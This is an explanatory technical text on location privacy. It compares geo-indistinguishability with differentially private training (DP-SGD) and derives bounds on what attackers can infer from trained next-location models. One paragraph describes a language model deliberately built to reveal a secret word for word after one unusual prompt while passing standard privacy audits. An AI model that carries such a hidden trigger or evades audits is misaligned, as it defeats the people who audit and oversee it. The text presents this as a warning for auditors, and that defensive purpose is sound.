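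Under the restated guarantee, suppose the attacker must have at most a 60% chance of picking the right one of two places 200 metres apart. The noise then has to move reports by 1 km on average, and one report in twenty lands more than 2.3 km away. Oya and colleagues consider this acceptable for a weather forecast but not for finding a nearby café. A level of 0.01, which is realistic for standard differential privacy when counting people in a database, would require an average shift of 20 km to protect places 100 metres apart. Counts need little noise because one person barely changes a count over thousands of people, whereas a location report depends entirely on one person.

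After adding the noise, the phone can reduce the error by adjusting the reported point again, based on the places people in general visit most. This is post-processing, so the privacy guarantee stays the same. In a test on Gowalla check-ins, Oya and colleagues found that this adjustment cut the average error by 37% to 47%. The distance within which 95% of reports fell shrank by only 10% to 21%, so reports with large errors remained common.

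They also compared planar Laplace noise with Gaussian noise and with noise spread evenly over a circle, all with the same average shift. At every distance where any of the three offered reasonable privacy, the attacker made more errors on average against the Gaussian and circular noise than against planar Laplace noise. Andrés and colleagues found that planar Laplace noise gave the best average protection of the mechanisms they tested that were not tailored to what the attacker knows. They did not test Gaussian or circular noise, so the two findings do not necessarily conflict. Their comparison included a method that reports only which of nine large squares the user is in, and another that was optimal against an attacker with no prior knowledge of the user's location.

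Geo-indistinguishability, however, limits how strongly a report can favour one place over another, rather than guaranteeing an average error. With circular noise, a report rules out every place farther away than the circle's radius. With Gaussian noise, a report far from two places can favour one over the other by an arbitrarily large factor. Planar Laplace noise gives up some average protection in return for a limit that holds for every report. Oya and colleagues accept that this is a benefit, and conclude that users should configure geo-indistinguishability carefully rather than abandon it.

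Tests on real movement data suggest that the noise in the running example is too weak. Mendes, Cunha and Vilela (2020), in *Impact of Frequency of Location Reports on the Privacy Level of Geo-indistinguishability*, tested planar Laplace noise at several settings against attackers who knew people's general movement patterns. They found relevant protection only when ε_g was 4 per kilometre or less, which means an average shift of at least 500 metres. The running example uses 6.9 per kilometre. The threshold is specific to their data and attacks, and they describe choosing the parameter as an open problem.

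### Sparse areas and distances that adapt

Even a well-chosen ε_g gives uneven protection, because the number of places within 200 metres varies. In a city centre, a shift of that size might leave hundreds of shops and flats as possible locations, but in the countryside it might leave a single farmhouse. Chatzikokolakis, Palamidessi and Stronati (2015), in *Constructing elastic distinguishability metrics for location privacy*, note that the problem also arises within cities. A report accurate to 300 metres may still reveal that a person is at a large hospital. If the user sets enough noise for the countryside, reports from town are useless, but the lower noise that suits the town gives little protection elsewhere.

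Their solution keeps metric differential privacy but replaces the straight-line distance with an "elastic" one. They first give each place a *privacy mass*, a score for how much cover it provides. Every place gets a small amount for the space it takes up, plus more for the buildings, shops and restaurants that the public map OpenStreetMap shows there. They scale the scores so that an average place in the city has one unit of mass within 300 metres, while a place in empty country has one unit within 3 km.

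An algorithm then builds the distance measure as a network of links between places. It starts with no links, so all places are fully distinguishable, and adds links until each place has at least one unit of mass within a distance of ln(2). In each round, it links every place that doesn't yet meet this condition to the nearest one not yet within reach. An attacker choosing between a person's true location and any place within that distance can therefore favour one of them by a factor of two at most. Links are longer in sparse areas, so farms a kilometre or more apart can be as hard to distinguish as neighbouring shops in town.

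Planar Laplace noise does not work with such a distance, so the phone picks a report z from the list of all places with probability proportional to e^(−d(x, z)/2), where x is the true location. The probabilities must add up to one, which requires a different scaling factor for each true location. The differences between these factors can reveal up to as much about x as the exponent does, so the exponent is halved to keep the total within the privacy limit.

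Chatzikokolakis and colleagues built such a measure for greater Paris, with 562,500 squares of 100 metres, in less than a day on a small rented server. They compared it with planar Laplace noise set to give the same average error in the city centre, about 1.5 km. There, an attacker trying to name the exact place did about equally well against both. In the nearby suburb of Nanterre, where there are fewer places to choose from, the attacker's probability of error fell as low as 62% with planar Laplace noise. The elastic version kept that probability higher by adding more noise.

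The suburban result is based on only about 400 check-ins from each of two social networks. In the centre, the elastic version was also slightly worse against an attacker who only wanted to get close. On the Gowalla data, this attacker's median error was 1,056 metres under the elastic version and 1,180 metres under planar Laplace noise. The elastic version relies on crowded areas to provide cover even when the noise is small, but they do so only if the attacker cares which building someone is in.

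The protection also depends on how well the map measures cover. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues acknowledge that their scores count places without considering variety, so fifty restaurants score as high as a mix of fifty restaurants and shops. The scores also leave out opening hours, although a street of closed shops offers little cover at night. Buildings add to the score, so a large hospital with many buildings could count as a good place to hide. Hanna's phone might then add little noise while she works in the laundry, and her reports would still place her at the hospital.

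Xie and colleagues describe a version of geo-indistinguishability for vehicles that measures distance along the road network. Two points on opposite banks of a river may be 100 metres apart in a straight line but several kilometres apart by road, and this version would treat them as far apart. Reports therefore stay useful for estimating a driver's journey, but an attacker can learn which side of the river the driver is on.

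## Differentially private training and how its guarantee differs

Geo-indistinguishability protects a location before it leaves the phone. A company can instead collect exact traces and add randomness while it trains the model. The usual method, DP-SGD, modifies ordinary training to give standard differential privacy, which limits how much any one unit of the training data, such as one of Hanna's days, can affect the finished model.

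### Neighbouring datasets

Two datasets are *neighbouring* if they differ in exactly one unit. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, state the guarantee as a condition on a random training procedure M. For every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′, and every set S of possible models, M must satisfy:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

This resembles the condition for geo-indistinguishability, but the exponent is fixed instead of growing with distance. Suppose D contains Hanna's Thursday trace and D′ does not. If δ is zero, training is at most 2.7 times as likely to produce any given model with her trace as without it when ε is 1, and at most 148 times as likely when ε is 5. The same limits apply if D and D′ are swapped.

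The term δ allows rare exceptions. A procedure that picked one of N records at random and published it in full would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/N. Abadi and colleagues therefore prefer a δ smaller than 1/N.

Some versions of the definition, including the one Abadi and colleagues use, count adding or removing a unit as one change, while others count replacing a unit as one change. A replacement is a removal followed by an addition, so under the first convention its privacy loss can reach 2ε. This matters in any comparison with geo-indistinguishability, whose definition replaces one location with another.

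The limit holds whatever else the attacker knows. Abadi and colleagues assume an attacker who understands the training procedure, has the model's weights, and may control all the other training data.

Differential privacy with a finite ε requires that any output possible with Hanna's data also be possible without them. *SoK* (Buchholz, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2024), a review of private trajectory generation, describes published methods that violate this requirement. They count the routes in a dataset and add noise only to the counts of routes that occur. If Hanna is the only person who takes a certain route, its appearance in the output proves that she is in the data. These methods therefore don't satisfy differential privacy for any finite ε, although their developers had claimed that they did.

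### One step of DP-SGD

Ordinary training repeats one step many times. The computer takes a random group of examples, calculates which small change to the weights would most reduce the model's error on them, and makes that change. The *gradient* is the list of numbers that describes the direction of this change and how steeply the error falls along it.

A company could train normally and add noise to the final weights. But Abadi and colleagues point out that there is generally no useful limit on how far one example can move those weights, and enough noise for the worst case would ruin the model. DP-SGD limits each example's influence at every step instead:

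1. **Sample.** Put each of the N training examples in the group with probability q = L/N, so that the group has L examples on average.
2. **Clip.** Calculate the gradient g of each example separately. If it is longer than a chosen limit C, shorten it to C by dividing it by max(1, ‖g‖/C).
3. **Add noise.** Add up the clipped gradients, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate, and divide by L.
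4. **Update.** Change the weights by a small step against this noisy average.
5. **Account.** Add the privacy cost of the step to a running total.

Clipping matters most for unusual examples. If almost nobody else in the data visits Hanna's clinic, the model predicts her Thursday evening badly and her gradient is long. With C = 1, clipping scales a gradient of length 5 down to a fifth of its size. If σ is 4, the noise in any direction has a standard deviation four times the largest contribution Hanna can make. The model still learns a pattern that hundreds of commuters share, because their gradients add up while the noise stays the same size.

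The accounting uses the fact that random sampling leaves any one example out of most steps. Abadi and colleagues give a case with groups of 1% of the data, σ = 4, δ = 10⁻⁵ and 10,000 steps, so that training uses each example about 100 times. The best general theorem available at the time gave a total ε of 9.34, while their *moments accountant* gave 1.26 for the same training. Their method tracks how the logarithm of the likelihood ratio varies with the noise, which gives a much tighter total than adding up a worst case for every step. The noise needed for a fixed ε grows with the square root of the number of steps, so training four times as long requires about twice the noise.

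Everything that happens after training is post-processing, so the same ε guarantee holds against a customer who sends a million queries and an insider who copies the weights.

### What counts as one unit

The basic DP-SGD algorithm protects individual training examples, as *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a practical guide to private synthetic data, notes. In a next-location model, however, an example may not be a unit Hanna would recognise. Suppose the company cuts her trace into overlapping stretches, each with 24 hours of half-hourly records as the input and the next place as the answer. One record then appears in up to 49 examples, so the ε for that record can be 49 times the advertised figure.

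Suppose instead that the company makes each day one example and advertises ε = 1. That limit covers everything Hanna did on one Thursday, including the clinic visit and the tram ride home. But her weekly clinic visits are spread across ten examples, and her full ten weeks of data make up seventy. *Training Differentially Private Ad Prediction Models with Semi-Sensitive Features* (2024) gives the standard rule for a group of k examples, under which ε becomes kε and δ grows by a factor of (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). For the ten Thursdays, ε rises to 10 and δ rises from 10⁻⁵ to about 0.13. For all seventy days, the calculated δ exceeds 1, so the rule gives no guarantee.

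The same ε = 1 would cover only one half-hourly entry if the unit were a single record, but all ten weeks if the unit were the user.

Buchholz and colleagues recommend protecting the whole trajectory as a compromise. This prevents an attacker from exploiting connections between places in it, and it fits the way DP-SGD works. They warn that places such as home and work, which recur in many trajectories, still need special care.

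Protecting a trajectory is the same as protecting a user only if that user has one trajectory in the data, but researchers often treat the two as equivalent. *Generative Models for Synthetic Urban Mobility Data* (2024), a literature review, found only two publications that carefully handled several trajectories per user. The other private generators protected only users who contributed a single trajectory. *In Search of Lost Utility* (2020), which applies DP-SGD to models that generate trips, aims to provide "user-level (or in our case trajectory-level)" privacy.

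A company can protect whole users in two main ways. The first is to keep at most b examples per person and train with ε/b, so that all b together stay within ε. For Hanna, b = 10 means discarding sixty of her days and using ε = 0.1 for each of the rest. *Mind the Privacy Unit!* (2024) also describes the second, a version of DP-SGD that samples users instead of examples. It averages the gradients from each user's records before clipping, so Hanna's whole contribution to a step has length at most C, and the privacy accounting applies to her directly.

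### Limits on membership inference and reconstruction

If a model trained with a unit is hard to tell apart from one trained without it, the model cannot have retained much that is specific to that unit. An attacker trying to infer membership has to tell these two cases apart. If both are equally likely beforehand and δ is zero, the attacker is right with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε). Geo-indistinguishability gives the same bound for telling two places apart, with ε_g · d in place of ε.

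Guo, Karrer and colleagues (2022), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in Private (Deep) Learning*, note that differential privacy gives little protection against membership inference at the values of ε that useful models need. At ε = 2, an attacker can be right 88% of the time about whether a record was in the training data. They also argue that membership is often the wrong concern, and give location data as an example.

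Reconstruction is harder because the attacker has to choose among many possible values. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (2022) shows that if the best attack that ignores the model succeeds with probability κ, then no attack on the model can succeed with probability above κ · e^ε. Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026), in *Beyond Indistinguishability*, use a slightly tighter limit:

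success ≤ e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/κ) + δ

The next table applies these limits to an attacker who wants to learn something about Hanna, assuming that δ is zero and that the unit covers everything the attacker wants to know.

| What the attacker wants to know | Best guess without the model | Limit at ε = 1 | Limit at ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether her trajectory was in the data | 50% | 73% | 99.3% |
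| Whether she was at the clinic or the gym | 50% | 73% | 99.3% |
| Where she was, if the likeliest place has a 5% chance | 5% | 13% | 89% |
| Where she was, among 4,556 equally likely places | 0.02% | 0.06% | 3.2% |

At ε = 5, the guarantee barely limits an attacker's ability to tell whether someone's data was used in training. It still strongly limits their ability to guess a place that could be anywhere in the city, but not once they have narrowed it to two options.

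These figures are worst cases over every possible procedure, and DP-SGD usually does better. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) calculates the risk from the full trade-off between false alarms and missed members, which contains more information than a single pair of ε and δ. For the 2020 US census data, with ε = 10.6, an attack could gain more than 99 percentage points over guessing under a standard analysis, but at most 52 under this one. For an attacker trying to learn whether someone has a disease that affects one person in 10,000, the gain was below 0.001 points. *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (2023) takes a similar approach to DP-SGD alone, with limits that depend on the attacker's prior knowledge of the target.

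### A game with an informed attacker

For locations, the size of an attacker's error can matter more than whether the guess is exactly right. Mukherjee and Lokam (2023), in *On the Query Complexity of Training Data Reconstruction in Private Learning*, use a game between a trainer and an attacker to bound that error.

The trainer and the attacker both know all the training data except one item, z, which the trainer chooses. The trainer adds z to the rest and trains the model n times with fresh randomness each time. The attacker sees all n models and guesses z. The score is the squared distance between the guess and z, averaged over the randomness in training. The attacker wants a method that keeps this average low even for the z that is hardest to guess.

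Their Theorem 9 gives a lower bound on the attacker's error, and the proof supplies the constant of 1/8:

average squared error ≥ (diam² / 8) · (2(1 − δ) / (e^ε + 1))ⁿ

Here diam is the greatest distance between two possible values of z. To prove the bound, Mukherjee and Lokam let the trainer choose only between the two values farthest apart. A guess cannot be within half that distance of both, so an attacker who is accurate for each must be able to tell which one the trainer used. Differential privacy limits how well anyone can distinguish them. The fraction in the formula is the smallest possible overlap between the distributions of models for the two values, where 1 means the models reveal nothing about the choice.

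The next table shows the bound applied to one location in a city 20 km across, with a negligible δ. Error is measured as root mean square.

| | ε = 1 | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction 2(1 − δ)/(e^ε + 1) | 0.54 | 0.013 |
| Minimum error with one model | 5.2 km | 820 m |
| Minimum error with two models | 3.8 km | 95 m |
| Models needed before an error of 200 m is possible | 12 | 2 |

Mukherjee and Lokam call n the number of "queries", but each query is a new training run. Questions to a finished model are post-processing, so an attacker who asks the same model a thousand questions is still limited by the figures for one model. A company that retrains every month on the same traces and releases each version gives the attacker a larger n.

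The 820 metres does not describe a circle of uncertainty around Hanna, because average squared error depends heavily on rare large mistakes. For example, a procedure that reports the correct one of two places 20 km apart with probability e⁵/(1 + e⁵), and the other place otherwise, satisfies ε = 5. By trusting the report, an attacker would be exactly right 99.3% of the time, but the occasional 20 km mistake brings the root-mean-square error to 1.6 km. Mukherjee and Lokam use a procedure of this kind to show that their bound has the best possible dependence on ε, δ and n.

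The bound also concerns only the target that is hardest for the attacker. An attacker who always guesses the main station will be right about people who were there, however the model was trained. The bound holds only if the possible locations lie within a limited area, because standard differential privacy does not account for distance. Mukherjee and Lokam prove a separate bound for metric privacy without this restriction.

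Guo and colleagues earlier published a bound of the same type, which covers one training run and attackers whose guesses are right on average. Mukherjee and Lokam object that at small values of ε this bound requires errors larger than the data's range allows. For images of 784 pixels, this happens whenever ε is below 5.28.

### Memorisation and extraction have separate limits

Memorisation and extraction also have different limits under differential privacy, which Che, Xu and Yuan (2026) calculate in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*. They measure memorisation as the average rise in a model's score for an item when that item replaces another in the training data, with scores between 0 and 1. Under ε-differential privacy with δ = 0, the rise is at most tanh(ε/2), which is 0.46 at ε = 1 and 0.99 at ε = 5. This limit is the same for every item, however easy it is to guess.

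The limit on extraction depends on κ, the probability that an attacker's best guess is right without the model. A κ of at most τ · e^(−ε) is enough to keep the attacker's success below a level τ of 50% or less. For a 10% success rate, this means a κ of at most 3.7% at ε = 1, or 0.067% at ε = 5. The second figure corresponds to guessing among about 1,500 equally likely places. An attacker looking for someone's most visited place could easily beat those odds by naming a popular spot. A whole evening's route is much harder to guess, so the same guarantee protects it better, provided the route is not predictable from the person's home and workplace.

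Che and colleagues also find that the cap on memorisation rises to 1 − e^(−kε/2) if an item appears k times and k is even. Hanna's data contain at least ten clinic records. If the guarantee covers single records and ε = 1, the cap for all ten is 0.993, so a model could satisfy the guarantee and still memorise her clinic habit almost completely.

Liu and colleagues conclude more broadly from the role of κ that differential privacy limits how much the model improves an attacker's guess, but not how good the guess is in absolute terms. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, on emails from the company Enron and compared it with the original. The fine-tuned model was likely to produce some fragments, but the original was almost as likely to produce them. Fine-tuning made other fragments much more likely, but extracting them was still very unlikely. Liu and colleagues propose measuring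 extraction directly, by the average number of queries an attacker would need.

The same study may explain why Kouam and colleagues found only a weak connection between memorisation and successful attacks on location traces. In the GPT-2 tests, the model's raw confidence in a fragment tracked extraction closely, and did so better than scores that corrected for how predictable the fragment was. Kouam and colleagues' magnitude score makes this kind of correction by subtracting the average for similar trajectories.

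Che and colleagues show that the two limits do not conflict with this result. If differential privacy holds and extraction succeeds more often than τ, the secret was easy enough to guess that κ exceeded the threshold. They also prove that extraction and memorisation do not control each other when memorisation is measured by the scores auditors normally use.

In one of their constructions, the model gives the true next item and a decoy equal probability at every step. Applied to one of Hanna's days, with 48 half-hourly places, it would give her route a far higher score than a model that had never seen it. But about 280 trillion other routes would score the same, and nothing in the model would distinguish hers. Kaplan, Mansour and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Perspective on Memorization and Reconstruction*, give a simpler case, in which someone publishes, for each pair of bits in a random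 record, only whether the two are equal. A person who already has the record can easily recognise it, but nobody else can guess noticeably more than half of its bits.

A model can also be built the opposite way, so that it reveals a secret after one unusual input and otherwise behaves like a model that was never trained on the secret. Che and colleagues built a version using language models with over a billion parameters. One prompt recovered the secret word for word, while standard audits found nothing wrong. Building such a model requires control of the training run, so the result is mainly a warning about audits of suppliers that have something to hide.

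Ordinary fine-tuning produces a milder form of the same mismatch. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, planted artificial emails of varying randomness in training data for Google's Gemma 3 model. The emails that were easiest to reconstruct were less random than those that gave the strongest membership signal. An audit that uses only one kind of planted example can therefore underestimate the risk of either reconstruction or membership inference.

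Neither limit prevents an attacker from learning about the group as a whole. Bouras and colleagues note that differential privacy gives no guarantee against *property inference*, which targets facts about the dataset. A differentially private model could still reveal that many users of an app travel to the same clinic on Thursdays.

### The two guarantees side by side

The next table compares geo-indistinguishability, as Andrés and colleagues define it, with the guarantee that DP-SGD provides.

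| | Geo-indistinguishability | DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|
| What the guarantee compares | Two possible positions for the same record | Training data with and without one unit |
| How the limit varies with distance | The exponent grows in proportion, as ε_g · d | It stays at ε for any distance |
| Where the noise goes | Into each location, before collection | Into the gradients, during training |
| Whom the user must trust | The software on the phone | The company that collects the traces and trains the model |
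| Default privacy unit | One location report | One training example, often a trajectory |

The first row determines which attackers each method can stop. Geo-indistinguishability protects only where Hanna was, while user-level DP-SGD also limits what the model reveals about whether she is in the data.

Geo-indistinguishability's clearest advantage over DP-SGD is that it requires less trust in the company. DP-SGD needs exact traces, so the company holds a full record of Hanna's clinic visits until it deletes them. The noise in the model protects her from an insider who has only the model, but not from someone who steals the database. Buchholz and colleagues describe protection on the user's own device as stronger, but say it may reduce accuracy more.

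### Converting one parameter into the other

For a single record, the two limits are directly comparable if standard differential privacy counts moving the record as one change. One exponent is ε and the other is ε_g · d, so they are equal at the distance:

d = ε / ε_g

With ε = 5 and the running value of ln(4) per 200 metres, the two limits are equal at about 720 metres. Geo-indistinguishability is tighter below that distance and looser above it. For the clinic and the gym, 50 metres apart, it allows a likelihood ratio of at most 1.41, compared with 148 under ε = 5. For Hanna's flat and her workplace, six kilometres apart, it allows a ratio of about 10¹⁸, while the standard limit is still 148. If the company counts only additions and removals as single changes, moving a record counts as two, so the limit for a move can be as loose as ε = 10 and the crossover is at about 1.4 km.

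Standard differential privacy has to cover every possible change, including a move from one edge of the city to the other. Across 20 km, the running ε_g gives:

ε = 0.00693 per metre × 20,000 metres ≈ 139

An ε of 139 allows a likelihood ratio of about 10⁶⁰, which gives no useful protection. To reduce ε to 5, the phone would have to use an ε_g of 0.00025 per metre, and planar Laplace noise would then move each report by 8 km on average. For ε = 1, the average shift would be 40 km, twice the width of the city.

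The figure of 139 limits what the blurred report reveals, and the same limit applies to the model because training on the report is a form of post-processing. It is not an estimate of how much a trained model would leak, since training combines each report with thousands of others.

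## What input noise guarantees about the trained model

Suppose Hanna's phone adds planar Laplace noise to each location, and the company trains its next-location model only on the noisy records. The geo-indistinguishability guarantee then also applies to the model, so an attacker who uses the model cannot distinguish two possible positions of one record any better than they could from the noisy record itself.

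### From the noisy record to the model

This follows from the post-processing rule. *DP-MIND* (2026), a paper on private question answering over long texts, states the rule for both standard and metric differential privacy.

The rule is not specific to next-location models, but applying it to them takes only a few steps. Take one of Hanna's records and hold all the other records fixed. Her phone turns the true position x into a noisy position z, and the company trains on z together with the other noisy records. Once z is known, the chance of ending up with a particular model is the same whether z came from x or from another position x′, because training uses neither. Moving the true position therefore changes only how likely each z is, by a factor of at most e^(ε_g · d(x, x′)). Averaging over all possible values of z preserves that limit, so for every set S of possible models:

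Pr[model ∈ S, given x] ≤ e^(ε_g · d(x, x′)) · Pr[model ∈ S, given x′]

In the running example, training is at most 1.41 times as likely to produce any given model if the record came from the clinic as if it came from the gym 50 metres away. The same limit applies to anything an attacker calculates from the model.

This argument holds however the company trains the model, whatever the network's size and however badly it overfits. In the worst case, the model stores its training data exactly, and an attacker recovers the noisy record.

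Reusing a record in several training examples also doesn't weaken the guarantee from input noise, because the phone draws the noise once and extra copies of the same noisy point reveal nothing more. Under DP-SGD, by contrast, a half-hourly record that appears in 49 training examples can have 49 times the stated ε.

### How the true location can get back in

The guarantee fails if the true location reaches the training process by another route. The most tempting route is through the labels, the correct answers that the model learns to predict. Noisy labels reduce accuracy, so a developer might blur the recent places in the model's input but keep the exact next place as the label. The training data would then include the exact location of Hanna's clinic as the label for Thursday evening.

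*Ball Differential Privacy* (Margaryan and Gupta, 2026) makes a similar exception explicitly. Its method protects a classifier's training data by hiding any change to a record within a chosen radius. It treats records with different labels as infinitely far apart, so labels have no protection. That may be acceptable when the label is the topic of a news article, but in a next-location model the label is the person's next location, which is the information that needs protection.

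Other features in a record can also leak the location. A phone might attach the type of place, the speed of travel or the name of a Wi-Fi network. If these come from the true position, they can reveal it despite the noise. For example, the label "addiction clinic" can identify the building even when the noisy point is 300 metres away. Speeds and place types calculated from the noisy positions are safe, because they reveal nothing more about the true location than those positions do.

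Many models predict named places, so the company has to turn each noisy point into a place. This is post-processing if the company chooses the nearest place on a public map, but not if it uses the name of the café where someone checked in or chooses from a list it built by clustering exact traces. Margaryan and Gupta set a similar condition for the quantities that determine how much noise their method adds. Anyone who estimates those quantities from sensitive records must also protect the estimates or justify treating them as public.

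If the company tests several models on exact traces and releases the best one, the guarantee no longer covers the people in that validation data. Their traces influence the company's choice of model, though probably only slightly.

The guarantee also depends on the phone reporting the position only once. Developers sometimes add fresh noise to the training data on every pass to make a model more robust. Over 100 passes, the model would train on 100 independent reports of the same position, and the exponent in the guarantee would be 100 times larger. Separate records from the same place have a similar effect, so Hanna's weekly visits to the clinic weaken her protection.

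### How close an attacker can get

To turn the guarantee into a limit on extraction, we have to specify what the attacker knew beforehand. Suppose the attacker considers every point in a city 20 km across equally likely. After seeing the noisy point, the attacker's belief about the true position has the same shape as the noise, centred on that point. The best guess is therefore the noisy point. The next table gives the chance that the noisy point lies within a certain distance of the true position, calculated with the formula Andrés and colleagues use for the length of a planar Laplace shift.

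| Distance from the true position | Chance that a blind guess falls within it | Chance that the best guess from the noisy record does |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 0.0025% | 4.8% |
| 100 m | 0.01% | 15% |
| 200 m | 0.04% | 40% |
| 500 m | 0.25% | 86% |
| 1 km | 1% | 99.2% |

An attacker who has only the model can do no better than the figures in the last column. Andrés and colleagues did not study trained models, so this limit is derived here from their definition and formula. It ignores the edges of the city.

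The same limit holds for every kind of noise that satisfies geo-indistinguishability. If all positions start out equally likely, the probability the attacker assigns to a position can fall by at most a factor of e^(ε_g) with each metre from the best guess. With planar Laplace noise, it falls at exactly that rate in every direction, so the probability is as concentrated near the guess as the guarantee allows.

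Kulynych and colleagues recommend subtracting the success rate of a blind guess before judging an attack. Here a blind guess is almost always wrong, so nearly all of the 4.8% success rate comes from the record. The record makes the attacker about 1,900 times more likely to guess within 50 metres, but about 19 in 20 guesses still miss.

### What a map adds

Real attackers have maps, so they can rule out places without homes, such as reservoirs, when guessing where someone sleeps. If the remaining places are equally likely, the best guess is the one nearest to the noisy point. The next table, calculated from the same noise distribution, shows how often that guess is right when the places form a square grid.

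| Distance between neighbouring places | Chance of naming the right one |
|---|---|
| 20 m | 0.3% |
| 100 m | 6% |
| 200 m | 18% |
| 500 m | 58% |
| 1 km | 90% |

Houses in a dense district might be 20 metres apart, and clinics a kilometre or more. With the same noise, a map of places 500 metres apart raises an attacker's chance of guessing within 50 metres of the true location from 4.8% to 58%, because a correct guess names the exact place.

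Real places don't form a grid, and some are likelier than others. A theorem by Margaryan and Gupta leads to a limit for any arrangement. Suppose the attacker knows that a record lies within r metres of some landmark, and that the best guess without the model is right with probability κ. Setting the parameter in their theorem to ε_g · r gives:

success ≤ κ · e^(ε_g · r)

If there are 50 equally likely addresses within 200 metres of a tram stop, a blind guess is right 2% of the time, and the model can raise this to at most 8%. If an area of the same size has four equally likely farmhouses, a blind guess is right 25% of the time and the limit is 100%, so the theorem offers no protection.

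The limit is also useless when the attacker already strongly favours one place. Oya and colleagues point out that their minimum probability of error applies only if the two candidate places are equally likely beforehand. An employer who is already nearly certain that Hanna was at the clinic may have almost no chance of being wrong.

The model can even supply part of the map. If thousands of people visit the same hospital, the noise in their records largely averages out, and the model can learn that many people from Hanna's district go there. The post-processing argument holds those other records fixed, so it does not limit what they reveal about people like her.

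A high success rate may therefore come more from the map than from Hanna's own record. Comparing an attack with the best blind guess is meant to correct for this, but *Data Reconstruction* (Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) shows that the comparison can hide a real leak. In its example, about half the images in a dataset are copies of the Mona Lisa and the rest are photos of private citizens. An attacker who needs to recover only one image can blindly guess the Mona Lisa and succeed nearly 100% of the time, so even an attack that recovers a private photo cannot beat the blind guess.

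Cohen and colleagues instead score each guess against both the real data and fresh data from the same population. For location records, "someone was at the central station" would score well on both, while "someone was in this farmhouse at 3 a.m." would usually score well only if the real data contained such a record. Repeated success with guesses like the second is therefore evidence of extraction.

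### A limit on the average error

Mukherjee and Lokam prove a more general limit, using the game in which the attacker knows every record except one. Their Theorem 13 covers training procedures that satisfy metric differential privacy. For locations on a plane, it gives:

average squared error ≥ c / (n · ε_g²)

Here n is the number of independent releases the attacker sees, and c is a positive constant whose value the paper does not state. The average is over the randomness in the noise and training, for the location that is hardest for the attacker. This bound works for an unlimited area, unlike the paper's bound for standard differential privacy.

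The proof reduces reconstruction to a choice among a few candidate positions, all at least a certain distance apart. An attacker whose estimate always fell within half that distance of the truth could identify the right candidate. Metric differential privacy limits how much one model can reveal about which candidate is right. For two candidates a distance d apart, the average log-likelihood ratio is at most (ε_g · d)²/2, and for n independent models this bound is n times as large.

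If the candidates are close enough together, an attacker cannot reliably choose between them even with n models, and so must often miss by at least half the spacing. The widest spacing at which this argument works is proportional to 1/(ε_g · √n), and squaring it gives the bound.

Without the constant, the theorem shows how the error changes but does not give a distance in metres. The two-place formula that Mukherjee and Lokam prove for standard differential privacy can give one for a single release. For two places 320 metres apart, with an exponent of about 2.2 between them, the formula gives a root-mean-square error of at least 50 metres, whatever noise the phone uses to satisfy the guarantee. This figure is derived from their proof and is not part of Theorem 13.

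Planar Laplace noise gives considerably more protection than this minimum. An attacker who treats the noisy point as the true location has a root-mean-square error of √6/ε_g, or 353 metres. Averaging n independent reports divides this error by √n, so 100 reports reduce it to 35 metres. Mukherjee and Lokam analyse this averaging attack to show that their bound is nearly as strong as possible. On the plane, the attack's squared error and their lower bound on squared error are both proportional to 1/(n · ε_g²).

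As with DP-SGD, querying one finished model any number of times counts as n = 1. With input noise, retraining on the same noisy records also keeps n at 1. A company could train a hundred models from different random starting points without increasing n, because all of them would be post-processing of the same noisy data. The number n grows only when the phone adds fresh noise to the same position and a new model uses the result. Under DP-SGD, n grows with every released model, because each retraining uses the exact traces again.

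Theorem 13 assumes that the record could be anywhere on the plane, so it does not rule out an attacker using a map to narrow down the possible locations. An attacker who knows that Hanna was at one of three distant clinics can locate her far more easily.

### What the noise does not hide

The noise changes only the coordinates. Each record still carries Hanna's identifier and the time, and the company still knows how many records she has. A model trained on these records could reveal that she uses the app every Thursday at six, even if it reveals little about which building she is in.

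The times of records can also reveal places. Suppose an app makes a record only when its user stops moving, or can't make one in a hospital basement because there is no signal. Whether a record exists then depends on the true location, so the training data contains information about that location beyond the noisy coordinates. The phone could avoid this by reporting on a fixed schedule and sending a random point when it has no signal.

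Geo-indistinguishability, by design, still lets an attacker infer the rough area. The attacker's best guess is within 500 metres of the true location 86% of the time, which is usually enough to tell which district Hanna sleeps in.

A model can also memorise the noisy record. An attacker might extract the noisy coordinates to the last digit, and an audit like that of Kouam and colleagues could show strong memorisation, without breaching the guarantee. Extraction can still do harm. For example, if the company has shared the same noisy records with a partner under different identifiers, the attacker can match the exact digits to find the rest of Hanna's trace in the partner's copy.

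### Why presence has no distance

Geo-indistinguishability compares two positions of a record that exists, so it doesn't limit membership inference. Mukherjee and Lokam define the distance between two datasets by pairing each record in one with a record in the other, adding up the distances within the pairs, and taking the smallest total over all pairings. If only one dataset contains Hanna's record, a record is left unpaired. The distance between the datasets is then undefined, so the guarantee doesn't limit how easily an attacker can tell them apart.

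*Composition in Differential Privacy for General Granularity Notions* (Guerra-Balboa, Miranda-Pascual and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar division in standard differential privacy. The guarantee protects the number of records if neighbouring datasets differ by the addition or removal of a record, but not if they differ only in the value of one record. Geo-indistinguishability is like the second version, so a company could publish the exact number of records from every user without violating it.

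A trained model can also reveal, less directly, whether someone supplied data. Many models learn a separate list of numbers for each user. If the company reserved an identifier for someone who never supplied data, that person's numbers may still be at their starting values. An insider with access to the weights could notice this no matter how much noise the phones had added.

Margaryan and Gupta argue that participation is often already known, and that the content of a record is what needs protection. Their argument does not fit an app for patients in recovery, where a person's use of the app must itself be kept secret.

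*Optimal Geo-Indistinguishable Mechanisms for Location Privacy* (2014) notes that metric differential privacy works for any set of secrets, with a distance that suits the application. A designer could therefore try to extend the guarantee by adding "no record" as an extra point, at a chosen distance R from every place on the map. No published theorem covers this design, but its consequences follow from the definition of metric differential privacy.

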